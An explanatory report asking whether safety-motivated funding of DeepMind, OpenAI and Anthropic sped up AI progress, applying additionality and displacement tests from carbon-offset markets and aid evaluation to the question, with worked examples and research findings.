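# Did safety-motivated funding speed up AI? What additionality tests can show

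## What does it mean to ask whether safety-motivated funding sped up AI?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, all took early money from people who thought such systems might one day be catastrophic. Critics argue that this money, and the researchers who came with it, brought dangerous AI closer. Several of the funders and their defenders answer that the labs would have raised the money elsewhere.

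Both answers are claims about what would have happened without the funding, which nobody observed. People who trade carbon offsets or evaluate aid have long argued over such claims. They use the term additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the support.

### The money and the people

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, is the funder who comes up most often. A four-hour meeting in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), convinced him that AI threatened humanity. He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The other major funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, which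 tries to work out where donations do the most good.

| Lab | Date | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Between its start in 2010 and its sale to Google in 2014 | Early stakes | Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| OpenAI | From 2015 | Founding donations | Elon Musk, among others |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $124 million (the whole round) | Jaan Tallinn as lead investor |
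| Anthropic | 2022 | $500 million | FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange |

The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Musk and Sam Altman as OpenAI's supporters at its founding. Fortune (2020) described Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor, which interviewed him, reported that he offered to pay for safety research there but put no money in. The table follows Semafor's account because it is more specific.

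Safety-minded people could have sped up AI through four channels: grants and donations, investments, hires, and research results. A grant may buy influence but, unlike an investment, it doesn't buy shares. A respected lead investor may also draw in others. Some researchers joined labs out of concern about AI and then did work that made the systems stronger. According to people who spoke to Semafor, Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, helped advance the OpenAI language models that became ChatGPT. Research results can also speed up AI, because a method devised for safety can make a product better. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer.

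Money counts as safety-motivated if the funder gave it for safety reasons, whatever the lab then spent it on. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money Open Philanthropy directs, filed its 2017 grant to OpenAI under risks from advanced AI, while noting that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. A definition based on how the money was used would exclude that grant, which is among those critics object to most.

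Funders often have mixed motives. Fortune reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's views on superintelligent machines influenced Musk, who gave money to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and that OpenAI began as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Wanting a counterweight is partly a safety motive and partly rivalry. It seems fair to count Musk as a safety-motivated funder, since he had also paid for research on AI's risks, which a mere competitor has little reason to do.

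Peter Thiel, whose venture firm Founders Fund also backed DeepMind, does not count as a safety-motivated funder, though the evidence on his reasons is thin. A Shortform (2026) summary of a podcast with Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, describes the investment as venture capitalists backing an improbable bet, which is a commercial reason. But Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg got their chance to pitch Thiel through a conference that MIRI ran, so concern about safety may have helped bring about the investment without being his motive. The decision on Musk could reasonably go the other way, and it affects whether much of OpenAI's founding counts as safety-motivated, so any total is worth stating both with and without him.

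### The outcome nobody observes

Additionality is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with the support and Y₀ is the outcome without it. UKIB, a British public investment bank, uses the same subtraction for its deals. The counterfactual baseline is the best estimate of Y₀. It has to be an estimate because, once the donor has paid, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course and then takes a test. Nobody can find out what the same child would have scored after the same year on the standard course. Holland described two ways around the problem. The statistical way is to give some children the new course and others the standard one, then compare their average scores. This gives an average effect but not the effect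 on any one child. The scientific way is to assume that things would otherwise have stayed the same. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed dark. Both ways rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

The effect of safety-motivated funding on AI progress is hard to estimate. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date, has only one history, so we can't compare average progress across many frontiers with and without the funding. We can compare labs that had safety-minded backers with labs that did not, but there are only a handful of labs, and the backers chose which ones to support. Most estimates therefore rely on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, for instance that investors would have treated a lab without its safety-minded backer much as they treated similar labs.

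Evaluators in other fields have accepted this limit. DCED's *Demonstrating additionality in working with the private sector*, a summary for aid donors, acknowledges that proving additionality is impossible, and the Offset Guide, a reference work on carbon credits, recommends asking how likely a project is to be non-additional. An honest answer about whether safety-motivated funding sped up AI will also be a range, supported by reasons.

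### Budget, lab and frontier

People in this dispute conflate three questions: whether the support raised a lab's budget, whether it made the lab progress sooner, and whether it advanced the frontier of AI sooner. They often use evidence about the budget to answer the question about the frontier.

A donation can raise a lab's budget by more or less than the amount given. If a donor gives a lab $10 million and another donor therefore withholds $4 million, the budget rises by only $6 million. Displacement is the share of a contribution that only replaces money or labour others would have supplied, which is 40% in this example. The opposite is crowding in, when a contribution attracts further money or people. If others add $5 million because of the same gift, the budget rises by $15 million.

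A donation can increase a lab's budget and speed up its work without advancing the frontier of AI. Suppose Lab A needs 24 months to build a certain system. A safety-motivated donor gives it $10 million that nobody else would have given, which raises its budget by the full amount. The lab buys more computing power and finishes in 18 months, six months sooner. But Lab B, which is richer, finishes an equally capable system in month 15 whether or not Lab A gets the gift, so the world has such a system in month 15 either way.

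The frontier date is the earliest finishing date among all the labs. If Lab B finishes in month B, the gift moves the frontier by

min(24, B) − min(18, B) months.

If Lab B's date is 15, the result is zero. If it is 21, the result is three, and if it is 30, the result is the full six. So Lab A's own gain is an upper limit on the result, provided that Lab B's date does not depend on what Lab A does.

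That proviso is doubtful, because Lab A may publish something that Lab B can copy, or its progress may frighten Lab B's owners into spending more. Suppose Lab B would have finished in month 21, but sees Lab A's early results and hurries to finish in month 14. The frontier has then moved forward by seven months, more than Lab A gained, and Lab A finishes second. Tallinn had a similar worry about Anthropic. He told Semafor that he was glad to have a lab focused on safety, but that he also saw "proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone go faster.

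### Why months

Time is a better unit for the effect on the frontier than dollars, shares of credit or test scores. The time shift is the gap between when a given capability arrived and when it would have arrived on the baseline. Dates remain comparable throughout, but dollars don't, because a sum that could transform a lab in 2015 would be a tiny part of a leading lab's budget now. A funder can deserve a large attribution share for something that would have happened anyway, and test scores lose their meaning once the best systems approach full marks.

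Evaluators in other fields already count changes in timing. AMION Consulting's *The Additionality of Housing Supply Interventions* (2022), a study for the British government, defines additionality to include activity that public support brings forward, as well as activity that would not otherwise have happened.

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes between an advancement and a speed-up. Ord applies the distinction to the whole of human history, but it also applies to a curve of AI capability. An advancement moves the curve earlier by a fixed amount, while a speed-up raises the rate of progress, which compresses the curve and makes the lead keep growing. With an advancement of six months, AI is six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been after both one year and ten. With a lasting speed-up of 5%, it is 0.6 months ahead after one year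 and six months ahead after ten.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that a temporary burst of progress can leave a permanent lead, but that if only some kinds of progress jump ahead, the others may hold them back. In AI, a lab that finds a better training method a year early may still have to wait for the chips needed to use it, and part of the lead may disappear. An estimate of the time shift therefore applies to a particular capability at a particular date, and one for 2020 may not hold for 2026.

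Ord also observes that if a change was bound to come anyway, whoever causes it first has only brought it forward. Farming is a likelier example of such a change than the phonetic alphabet, because it began independently in at least five parts of the world and the alphabet arose only once. The discovery that language models keep improving as they grow looks more like farming, since many well-funded groups were already training neural networks, though this is a judgement, and nobody has measured it. If it is right, a time shift is the natural first guess, and a claim of a permanent change of pace needs further evidence.

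### Without what?

Gillenwater (2012), in *How do you explain additionality?*, complained that people in the carbon market say a project "would not have occurred otherwise" and stop there. "Otherwise, except for what?" he asked. The same question applies to the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which has at least four possible baselines.

- The grant vanishes. OpenAI has $10 million a year less and is free to look for it elsewhere. The effect depends on how easily it could have found the money, and on what it would have cut if it could not.
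- Open Philanthropy spends the $30 million on something else. The effect now depends on the alternative too. University research on safety might have kept some talented people out of the labs. A grant to a rival lab might have moved the frontier just as far.
- OpenAI never exists. Its researchers still do, and many of them would have worked on AI at Google or in universities. This baseline gives the effect of the whole company, of which one donor's grant is a small part.
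- No safety movement ever arises. Yudkowsky does not persuade Tallinn, and Bostrom does not influence Musk. DeepMind loses some early backers and OpenAI loses one of its founding purposes. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it neglected safety, may have nothing to break away from.

The effects of individual grants need not add up to the effect of the movement as a whole. Suppose a lab has two donors, each of whom would have covered for the other. The lab would carry on as before if either one withdrew, but would close if both did. A defender of the funding could therefore show that every grant was replaceable without showing that the movement made no difference. Likewise, a large effect for the movement does not make any one grant important.

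People arguing about the 2017 grant switch between baselines in this way. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says it is a misunderstanding to think the grant helped create OpenAI. The chronology supports this, since the lab had already existed for more than a year. But a grant that played no part in creating OpenAI could still have sped up its work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which gave its director Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, rather than from the funding. This is consistent with the lab not being short of money, but doesn't prove it.

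Critics can err in the other direction by blaming the grant for everything OpenAI has built since. The Offset Guide describes the same mistake in carbon accounting, where anyone who uses the absence of the project as the baseline has already assumed that the project needed the money. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging spending proposals, instead compares each option with "business as usual", the outcome expected if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead.

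For any single grant or investment, the sensible default is to assume that the support was never given, that the money went to no other AI lab, and that everyone else responded as they would have done. This baseline tests the funders' defence, because the result depends mainly on whether other money was available. A donor choosing between uses for the next $30 million needs the spend-it-elsewhere baseline. Testing the charge that the safety movement as a whole started a race requires the no-movement baseline, which is by far the hardest to estimate because it means working out how dozens of people's careers would have differed from about 2009 onwards.

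### Faster and worse are different claims

Evidence that AI arrived six months early would not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Forethought's essay explains why for progress in general. If humanity ends at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, bringing all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. If progress itself causes the end, through some lethal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's quality of life without gaining one later.

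The same support might have led a single lab to build its systems earlier and make them safer, so a defender of that support can accept that it sped up the lab and still think it was worthwhile. The British Treasury's definition of additionality, which UKIB quotes, refers to "a real increase in social value" and so combines speed and safety in one figure. If we used that definition for AI, we would have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent it before we could estimate any speed-up. This report therefore asks only whether capabilities arrived earlier, and by how many months.

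## How do carbon offset markets test whether money made a difference?

A carbon offset is a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project kept out of the air. A polluter that buys the credit can emit an extra tonne. If the project would have gone ahead without the sale, the sale cuts no emissions, and the polluter's extra tonne raises the total. Offset programmes therefore had to write rules for deciding whether the money made a difference, and economists have since checked how well the rules worked.

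Many of the rules come from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which the Kyoto Protocol created in 1997. The CDM let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. Verra, a non-governmental organisation that certifies carbon projects, replaced the CDM's main test with its own version in 2024.

### The procedure

Verra's *Additionality Assessment* (2024) has four steps. A project must also meet a separate condition called regulatory surplus, which means that no law already requires it. A landfill owner who is legally required to burn off methane can't sell credits for doing so. The Offset Guide's *Strategies to Avoid Lower-Quality Carbon Credits* describes a harder case, in which the landfill is still too small for the law to apply but the owner expects it to grow, so the owner would soon have to control the gas anyway.

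In step one, the developer lists the realistic alternatives. The list must include building the same project without selling credits and, where realistic, carrying on as before. The developer then removes any alternative that breaks the law, unless the country systematically fails to enforce that law. If only the project itself is left, the project is not additional.

The developer then chooses between steps two and three. Step two, barrier analysis, is for projects that face an obstacle other than a poor return. For instance, banks may refuse to lend in that country, or households may not know that a better stove would save them money. The developer has to show that the barrier would stop the project, that at least one alternative could go ahead despite it, and that income from credits is "the decisive element" in overcoming it. Minutes of the developer's own board meetings can support the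 case but can't be the only evidence.

The requirement that credits be decisive is hard to meet. The Offset Guide gives the example of a developer who wants to capture methane and sell it through a nearby gas pipeline. Credits would cover the high cost of connecting to the pipeline, but methane sales would also cover it and still leave a competitive profit, so the credits would almost certainly not be decisive.

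Step three, investment analysis, compares the project's expected return with the return investors require or with the returns on the alternatives. Step four, common practice analysis, counts similar projects that went ahead without credits. Verra requires this step even for projects that have passed the earlier ones.

The CDM also had a rule about timing. The CDM Executive Board's *Guidelines on the Demonstration and Assessment of Prior Consideration of the CDM* required developers of projects that started from August 2008 onwards to notify the host country and the UN climate secretariat within six months of starting. Otherwise the auditor had to conclude that the credits had played no serious part in the decision to proceed. For older projects, developers had to show that they knew of the CDM before they began and that its benefits were "a decisive factor", for example through board minutes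 from the time. They also had to show that they kept pursuing registration while they built, and a gap of more than three years in the evidence meant that they failed this test. The rule makes sense because money that nobody expected can't have caused a decision. But a notice sent up to six months after the start is weak evidence of what the developer was thinking beforehand.

### A wind farm in numbers

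Suppose a company plans a wind farm in India. It puts in $10 million of its own money and borrows nothing. It expects to earn $1.3 million a year from electricity and to pay $300,000 a year in running costs and tax, for 20 years, after which the farm is worth nothing. All sums are adjusted for inflation. The internal rate of return is the rate r at which the yearly income of $1 million, discounted back to the start, equals the outlay:

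10 = 1 × (1 − (1 + r)⁻²⁰) / r

This gives a return of about 7.8%. Verra assumes by default that investors require a 9.13% return from an Indian energy project, so by this calculation nobody would build the farm. The table shows how changing the assumptions affects the result.

| Case | Yearly income after costs | Return | Against the required 9.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credits | $1.00 million | 7.8% | Falls short |
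| Credits worth $150,000 a year | $1.15 million | 9.7% | Clears it because of the credits |
| No credits, electricity income 10% higher | $1.13 million | 9.4% | Clears it without credits |
| Credits worth $50,000 a year | $1.05 million | 8.4% | Still falls short |

The test was designed for cases like the one in the second row. In the third row, raising electricity income by 10% reverses the result. Verra requires developers to vary their main assumptions, by at least 10% either way if they have no better guide, and the auditor then has to judge how likely the higher income is. A developer who privately expects $1.43 million a year from electricity could make a farm that would have been built anyway seem to need offset money just by reporting $1.3 million.

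If the company in the last row builds the farm at 8.4%, it was evidently willing to accept less than the required rate, and might have accepted 7.8% too. Verra still counts such a project as additional, but the project may not qualify for the quality label of the Integrity Council, which vets carbon credits. Ethical Marketing News reported in *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions* that the council rejected several renewable-energy methods in July 2024. It later accepted a revised method on condition that credits raise the return to the required level.

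The farm must also pass the count. Suppose India has 12 other wind farms of similar size that never sold credits, and eight of them relied on a subsidy that has since ended. Verra excludes those eight as essentially different, which leaves four farms, or 33% of the total (F = 1 − 8/12). A project is common practice, and therefore not additional, if F is above 20% and more than three farms remain. The farm fails, even though its return fell short. If Verra excluded nine farms, only three would remain and the farm would pass.

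### How well the tests have worked

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful check of the CDM's judgements. The researchers chose Indian wind power because earlier assessments had expected the CDM to do well there, since India had plenty of wind and the main obstacle seemed to be the high initial cost. Their data cover 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered for credits. They located each farm to the nearest village, estimated its distance from the electricity grid, and used hourly weather records to estimate its output.

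The study compared wind farms built in the same Indian state in the same year, which sold their power at the same regulated price and paid the same taxes. This avoided having to calculate each farm's return from figures that developers can adjust in their favor. If one farm is larger, windier and closer to the grid than another, it should be more profitable. So if somebody built the worse farm without credits, the better one would very likely have been built without them too.

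For example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, received credits in 2011. A developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits that same year at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari site offered about 5% less power per megawatt and was three miles further from a substation.

Calel and colleagues found a worse, unsubsidised farm in the same state and year for 257 of the 476 registered farms. Those 257 farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power, or about 27 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. These figures are minimums, because a farm can be non-additional even if no such comparison exists. The team also simulated a lottery for credits among all the farms. In 996 of 1,000 draws, fewer credits went to the clearly non-additional farms than under the CDM.

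The result assumes that no hidden costs made the subsidised farms less profitable than they looked. The team tested this with about 200 approved applications that matched no farm in the data, many of them perhaps for projects that proved unprofitable even with credits. If the method works, few of these should look obviously profitable, and only 6.8% did, against 54% of the farms that were built. When the team compared only farms in the same village and year, the share of registered farms that counted as obviously profitable fell to 13%, largely because few villages had both registered and unregistered farms. When they assumed that each obviously profitable farm would have been built anyway but smaller, the estimate of wasted credits fell from 27 million to about 8 million. The 52% figure is therefore better evidence that the CDM often failed than of how much it wasted.

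The same study suggests why the tests failed. Developers chose and paid their own auditors. According to leaked diplomatic cables, a senior Indian official admitted that the national authority took developers at their word on additionality. The CDM's board then approved over 95% of the requests that reached it. In Verra's *VT0008 and VT0009 Summary of Public Comments*, one commenter expects the same problem with Verra's newer tool, calling it "like a test one can take several times". Verra replied that it would consider the feedback in future updates.

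Other kinds of project have done little better. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had issued almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits so far. It estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. The share was 68% for destroying HFC-23 (an industrial greenhouse gas), 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The overall estimate does not separate projects that would have happened anyway from projects that exaggerated their results. It also counts wind power and improved forest management as zero because the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect, which does not rule out a real one.

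Estimates of what forest projects achieved depend heavily on the comparison used. Thales West and colleagues used synthetic controls. For each protected area, they combined unprotected areas into a stand-in with a similar history, then compared deforestation in the two. According to Probst and colleagues, including West, the projects achieved 8.2% of the reductions they had sold. Guizar-Coutiño's team compared individual patches of forest instead and estimated 42%. Much of the gap arises because the two teams studied different sets of projects. For the 26 projects that both studied, the estimates were 10.5% and 18.5%.

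Verra disputes such findings, arguing that developers choose areas where deforestation is an acute local threat and that synthetic controls miss the local factors behind it. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* goes further and says that West's conclusion "has been discredited". The argument about local threats is fair, since a synthetic control built from safer forest would make protection look useless. But two teams using different methods both put the 26 shared projects below 20%, so both methods would have to have missed the local threats for most of the credits to be valid. Verra has been more conciliatory towards other critics, replying that most of their recommendations match changes it was already making.

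### The same tests for an AI lab

Each test has a counterpart for a lab that took safety-motivated money. The last row of the table uses the paired comparison from the Indian study, which is not part of the official procedure but is probably the best test.

| Offset test | Question about an AI lab | Answer that suggests the support changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory surplus | Had the lab already committed itself to the work? | It had started, with the money in hand |
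| Alternatives | What else could the lab realistically have done, such as finding other backers, growing more slowly or joining a larger company? | It had an alternative that led to much the same work |
| Barrier analysis | Did something besides money hold the lab back, such as a lack of credibility with recruits, and did the support remove it? | Similar labs overcame the same obstacle alone |
| Investment analysis | Given what people knew at the time, would an ordinary investor or donor have paid for the same plan? | Others offered similar sums on similar terms |
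| Common practice | Did similar labs raise similar sums without safety-motivated money? | Several did |
| Prior consideration | Do documents from before the decision show that the lab was counting on the support? | Its plans were complete before the funder appeared |
| Paired comparison of Calel and colleagues | Did a less attractive lab raise as much in the same year without such money? | Yes |

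The investment test's calculation doesn't work for AI labs. A venture investor may accept a high chance of losing everything in return for a small chance of an enormous gain, so there is no agreed required rate of return to compare with, and a nonprofit, as OpenAI was in 2017, offers donors no return at all. That leaves evidence about who else was willing to pay. Verra accepts only figures that were valid when the investor decided, and that rule should carry over to AI funding. The billions that OpenAI raised after its products succeeded are weak evidence of who would have given it $10 million a year in 2017.

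In a working paper of the same title, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021) listed three requirements for the paired comparison: some of the activity must go unsubsidised, the researcher must know what makes one project plainly better than another, and there must be data on those features. They thought the method could work for innovation grants. Some AI labs have grown without safety-motivated backers, so the first requirement is met. The second is harder to meet. More wind is always better for a wind farm, but a lab with famous founders and few computers is neither plainly better nor plainly worse than one with unknown founders and many computers. India also had 870 unsubsidised wind farms to compare with, far more than there are AI labs. One good pair of labs might still be persuasive about one investment, but it could not show what percentage of investments made a difference.

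In *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), Chen, Ryan and Xu used data on Chinese manufacturers in the CDM to measure how much selection can distort such comparisons. The firms had promised to cut emissions by 20%, but their emissions rose by 49% over four years, compared with 25% at firms whose applications the CDM rejected. The economists attribute 70% of the rise to selection, because firms that were about to grow quickly were more likely to apply and to win approval. A funder that is good at picking promising labs will likewise see its labs grow quickly, whether or not it helped them.

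Offset tests also give a yes or no answer, but a lab might otherwise have found the same money a year later, or half of it right away. Allowing for smaller farms cut the Indian estimate by more than two-thirds. For a lab, the useful answer is how much money it would have lacked, and for how long.

### The incentive runs the other way

Carbon developers earn money by claiming that they could never have built their projects without credits, so auditors ought to be suspicious of that claim. Funders accused of speeding up AI have the opposite incentive, because they protect their reputations by saying that the recipients would have raised the money anyway. That claim deserves the same suspicion. Critics of the funders have an interest too, since a large effect makes their accusation stronger.

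This affects which statements deserve weight. Before anyone complained, the same funder may have told its own donors that its support was crucial to a lab. It had a motive to say so, as grantmakers like to look effective, but it can't have been trying to escape blame. A private note written before the grant, saying that the lab had plenty of other offers, would be better evidence for the defence than the same statement in an interview years later. The CDM's insistence on records from the time is therefore useful here, although it was meant for a different purpose.

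The burden of proof needs to change as well. Verra tells developers to read doubtful evidence conservatively, so a project that can't prove its case fails. This makes sense when the danger is a worthless credit. Applying the same rule to AI would mean concluding that a funder had no influence whenever nobody could document any. Calel and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence that a carbon project needed its subsidy is not evidence that it would have gone ahead without one. If nobody can settle whether funding made a difference to a lab, the estimate should have a wider range, and the effect should not be counted as zero.

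### One baseline for harm and benefit

Funders of AI labs often claim both that they did not speed up a lab, because it would have found the money elsewhere, and that their money paid for valuable safety work. These claims can conflict. If another donor would have given the same sum and the lab would have spent it the same way, the safety work would have happened anyway, and the funder cannot take credit for it. Similarly, a critic who argues that a grant sped up a lab because nobody else would have provided the money must also credit the grant with any safety research it funded.

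The rule is to measure both the harm and the benefit against the same counterfactual baseline, though the two may not shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a safety-motivated donor gives a lab $10 million, and the lab spends $8 million on making its systems more capable and $2 million on safety. Without the gift, an investor indifferent to safety would have supplied $9 million, and the lab would have spent it all on capability.

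| | With the gift | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on capability | $8 million | $9 million | −$1 million |
| Spending on safety | $2 million | $0 | +$2 million |

Here the donor can fairly make both claims, because the same baseline supports them. Tallinn's hope of displacing "money that doesn't care" has this form, but it needs evidence that the other investor existed and that the lab would have behaved differently with that investor's money. If the indifferent investor would have supplied only $3 million, the same gift raises spending on capability by $5 million, and the donor is responsible for that increase as well as the $2 million for safety.

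A funder's influence can likewise make a difference even when its money does not. Suppose another donor would have given OpenAI the same $30 million in 2017 without asking for a board seat. OpenAI's budget would have been the same without Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant's only effect would have come from what Karnofsky did as a director.

Carbon researchers have sometimes ruled out effects of this kind too quickly. Probst and colleagues describe a study of Chinese wind farms in which those with CDM support used larger turbines and more foreign technology. They argue that this can be attributed to the CDM only if the farms themselves were additional, which they apparently were not. But a developer who would have built a farm anyway might have chosen smaller turbines without the credits. In that case, the better turbines would be additional even though the farm was not. Showing this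 would take evidence that the credits changed the choice of turbine, since developers who already preferred large turbines may have been more likely to apply for CDM support.

To show that a board seat made a difference, a funder needs the same kind of evidence: a decision that the director changed, and a reason to think that whoever else held the seat would have decided differently. The single baseline applies here too, so a funder who claims credit for a director's good influence must also count anything the director did that helped the lab grow, such as reassuring recruits who would otherwise have stayed away.

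## How do aid evaluators detect money that only replaces other money?

Suppose a foreign donor pays for a school that the government had already planned to build. The government can now spend the money it would have used for the school on something else, perhaps a road or an army barracks. The donor has in effect paid for that instead, even though the donor can visit the school and count the pupils. Economists call aid fungible when the recipient can shift its own money in this way.

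An AI lab can do the same. If a donor gives it $2 million for safety research that it would have paid for anyway, the lab can spend $2 million of its own money on something else, such as computing power. So a gift can add nothing if the recipient would have paid for the work itself, or if another funder would have. Researchers who study aid to governments mostly look at the recipient's own spending, while those who study public investment in companies mostly ask whether private investors would have paid.

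### The displacement formula

If G is the size of a gift and d is the displaced share, then

net addition = G × (1 − d)

For a gift of $10 million:

| d | Net addition | What would have happened without the gift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | Nobody else would have given any of it |
| 0.7 | $3 million | Others would have given $7 million |
| 1 | Nothing | Others would have given all of it |
| −0.5 | $15 million | The lab would also have missed $5 million that the gift drew in |

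The share can exceed 1. If the $10 million gift deters a donor who would have given $12 million, the lab ends up with $2 million less than it would have had without the gift, and d is 1.2.

The value of d also depends on the period. If the lab would have found the same $10 million a year later, d is 0 for that year and 1 over the longer run.

### Where government aid ends up

Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, compared aid with government spending in developing countries from 1971 to 1990, controlling for income, schooling, infant mortality, farming and neighbouring countries' military spending. Across 38 countries, an extra dollar of aid was associated with 33 cents of extra government spending, and the rest seems to have let governments tax less. In a group of 14 countries with fuller data, much the same method gave 95 cents,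 which puts the displaced share at about 0.05 instead of 0.67.

The economists then used the smaller group to see whether cheap loans for a particular purpose raised spending on that purpose. A dollar lent for transport and communication raised spending on them by 92 cents. A dollar for energy raised energy spending by 36 cents, and a dollar for agriculture did not raise farm spending. They found no sign that loans ended up in military budgets, which was donors' greatest fear. When they estimated all the sectors together, the transport result held up, but the results for energy and agriculture varied with the spending data they used.

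Feyzioglu and colleagues suggested two reasons why transport money stayed in transport. Lenders often required the government to contribute to the same project, and roads and ports are large single projects that are hard to trim. Both reasons could apply to a lab. A donor can require the lab to match a grant for safety research, or can pay for work on which the lab spends nothing and so has no budget to cut.

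Other researchers have found that aid tends to stick where donors put it, which economists call the flypaper effect. Van de Walle and Mu, in *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid*, surveyed communities in Vietnam to see what happened after the World Bank financed repairs to rural roads. Local governments repaired fewer kilometres than the project intended but built more new roads. Some of the money had evidently moved from repairs to construction, though it still seems to have been spent on roads.

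*How do we know we get what we pay for?*, a World Bank blog post about the Vietnamese study, offers an explanation. A household that finds some cash can spend it on whatever it likes best, but a government consists of regions and departments with competing interests, and whoever receives the aid may manage to keep it. A lab has competing teams too, so a grant to a named safety team might raise that team's total budget if its leader can defend the existing funding. This is less likely if the chief executive sets every budget afresh each year.

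Bookkeeping can also make aid look more fungible than it is. *Is foreign aid fungible?*, a study of education and health aid, separates aid that passes through the government's budget from aid that does not. If a donor pays foreign teachers directly, the government's recorded spending on education doesn't rise, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the government diverted the money. Free computing time for a lab could cause the same mistake, because it lets the lab do more without adding to its cash.

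### Public investors in private companies

Development finance institutions (DFIs) resemble safety-minded investors more closely than aid donors do. They are government-backed investors that put about $90 billion a year into projects in poorer countries, mostly on commercial terms. Governments expect them to finance projects that private investors won't, but critics suspect that they take deals from willing private investors.

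This is hard to check because an entrepreneur negotiates with several investors in private and need not tell any of them what the others have offered. In *Wanted*, an essay on this problem, Paddy Carter points out that entrepreneurs have a reason to hide their other backers if the development finance institution (DFI) offers better terms. The DFI's staff have a reason to believe them, because the DFI rewards its staff for closing deals.

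Carter considered two remedies. The DFI could make entrepreneurs hold an auction, which would reveal any private investor willing to pay, but no entrepreneur would volunteer for an auction designed to produce the least generous terms. Or it could offer worse terms than private investors do, so that only entrepreneurs with no alternative would accept. To do that, the DFI would have to know what private investors would charge, and few DFIs have a mandate to make their terms deliberately unattractive.

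Even an entrepreneur who accepts worse terms may have had other offers. Some development banks charge more than the market rate and treat the borrower's acceptance as proof that their loan didn't replace a private one. But a borrower may turn down a cheaper private loan to get the political protection that comes with a government-backed lender, and then the bank has displaced private money. Similarly, a lab's founders might accept a lower price for their shares from an investor who shares their worries about AI. Their acceptance would show that they valued the investor, but it would be little evidence that they couldn't have raised the money elsewhere.

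### A test of the statistics

Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021), in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, tested whether statistical methods could detect displacement if researchers had unusually good data. They used a simulation, so they knew the right answer. In it, 90 countries each produced 50 possible projects in each of 20 periods. Development finance institutions (DFIs) went first, funding randomly chosen projects with expected returns in a certain band until their budget ran out. Private investors then financed every remaining project with an expected return above a minimum.

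Displacement is total if the DFIs' band lies entirely above that minimum, because they then take only projects that private investors would have financed, and it is zero if the band lies entirely below. The simulated researcher sees who financed each project but has only an imperfect measure of its expected return.

The simplest method is to ask how much total investment rises with each extra dollar from DFIs. The right answer is 0 if displacement is total and 1 if there is none. These are the average estimates from 1,000 simulations of each case:

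| Researcher's measure of average project quality in each country | Estimate when the truth is 0 | Estimate when the truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | −2.36 |
| Rough | 2.00 | −0.51 |
| Better | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Exact for everything a researcher could observe | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Without a measure of quality, the method makes development finance institutions (DFIs) that add nothing appear to attract $2.50 of other money with every dollar, and makes DFIs that displace nobody appear to drive private investors away. Even with the best measure, the usual statistical test would have rejected the true effect in every simulation.

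The errors arise because investment follows demand. If a DFI wants the same projects as private investors, both will invest most where good projects are plentiful, and the DFI will appear to have caused the boom in private investment. A DFI that takes only the projects private investors refuse will be busiest where private money is scarce, so it will appear to have caused the shortage. A safety-minded funder who backed only unpopular labs could look useless for the same reason.

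Comparing each country with its own past does not solve the problem, because the number of good projects changes over time. Carter and colleagues also tried a method that uses only changes in the DFIs' overall budgets, such as a rise decided by politicians at home. This method fails if DFIs raise more money whenever their favourite countries have good projects, but it can also fail when budgets change for unrelated reasons. When the simulated budgets shrank steadily for such reasons, the typical estimate was 8.43 although the true value was 0, because the countries that started with the most good projects had lost both DFI money and good projects over the same years.

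The team then tried comparing individual deals. In one simulation, DFIs financed 1,200 projects, none of which was additional. A researcher would still have judged 872 of them additional because private investors rarely financed anything similar, but that was because the DFIs had taken most projects of that kind first. So if a safety-minded investor has already filled a place in a lab's funding round, the absence of ordinary investors is weak evidence that none would have joined.

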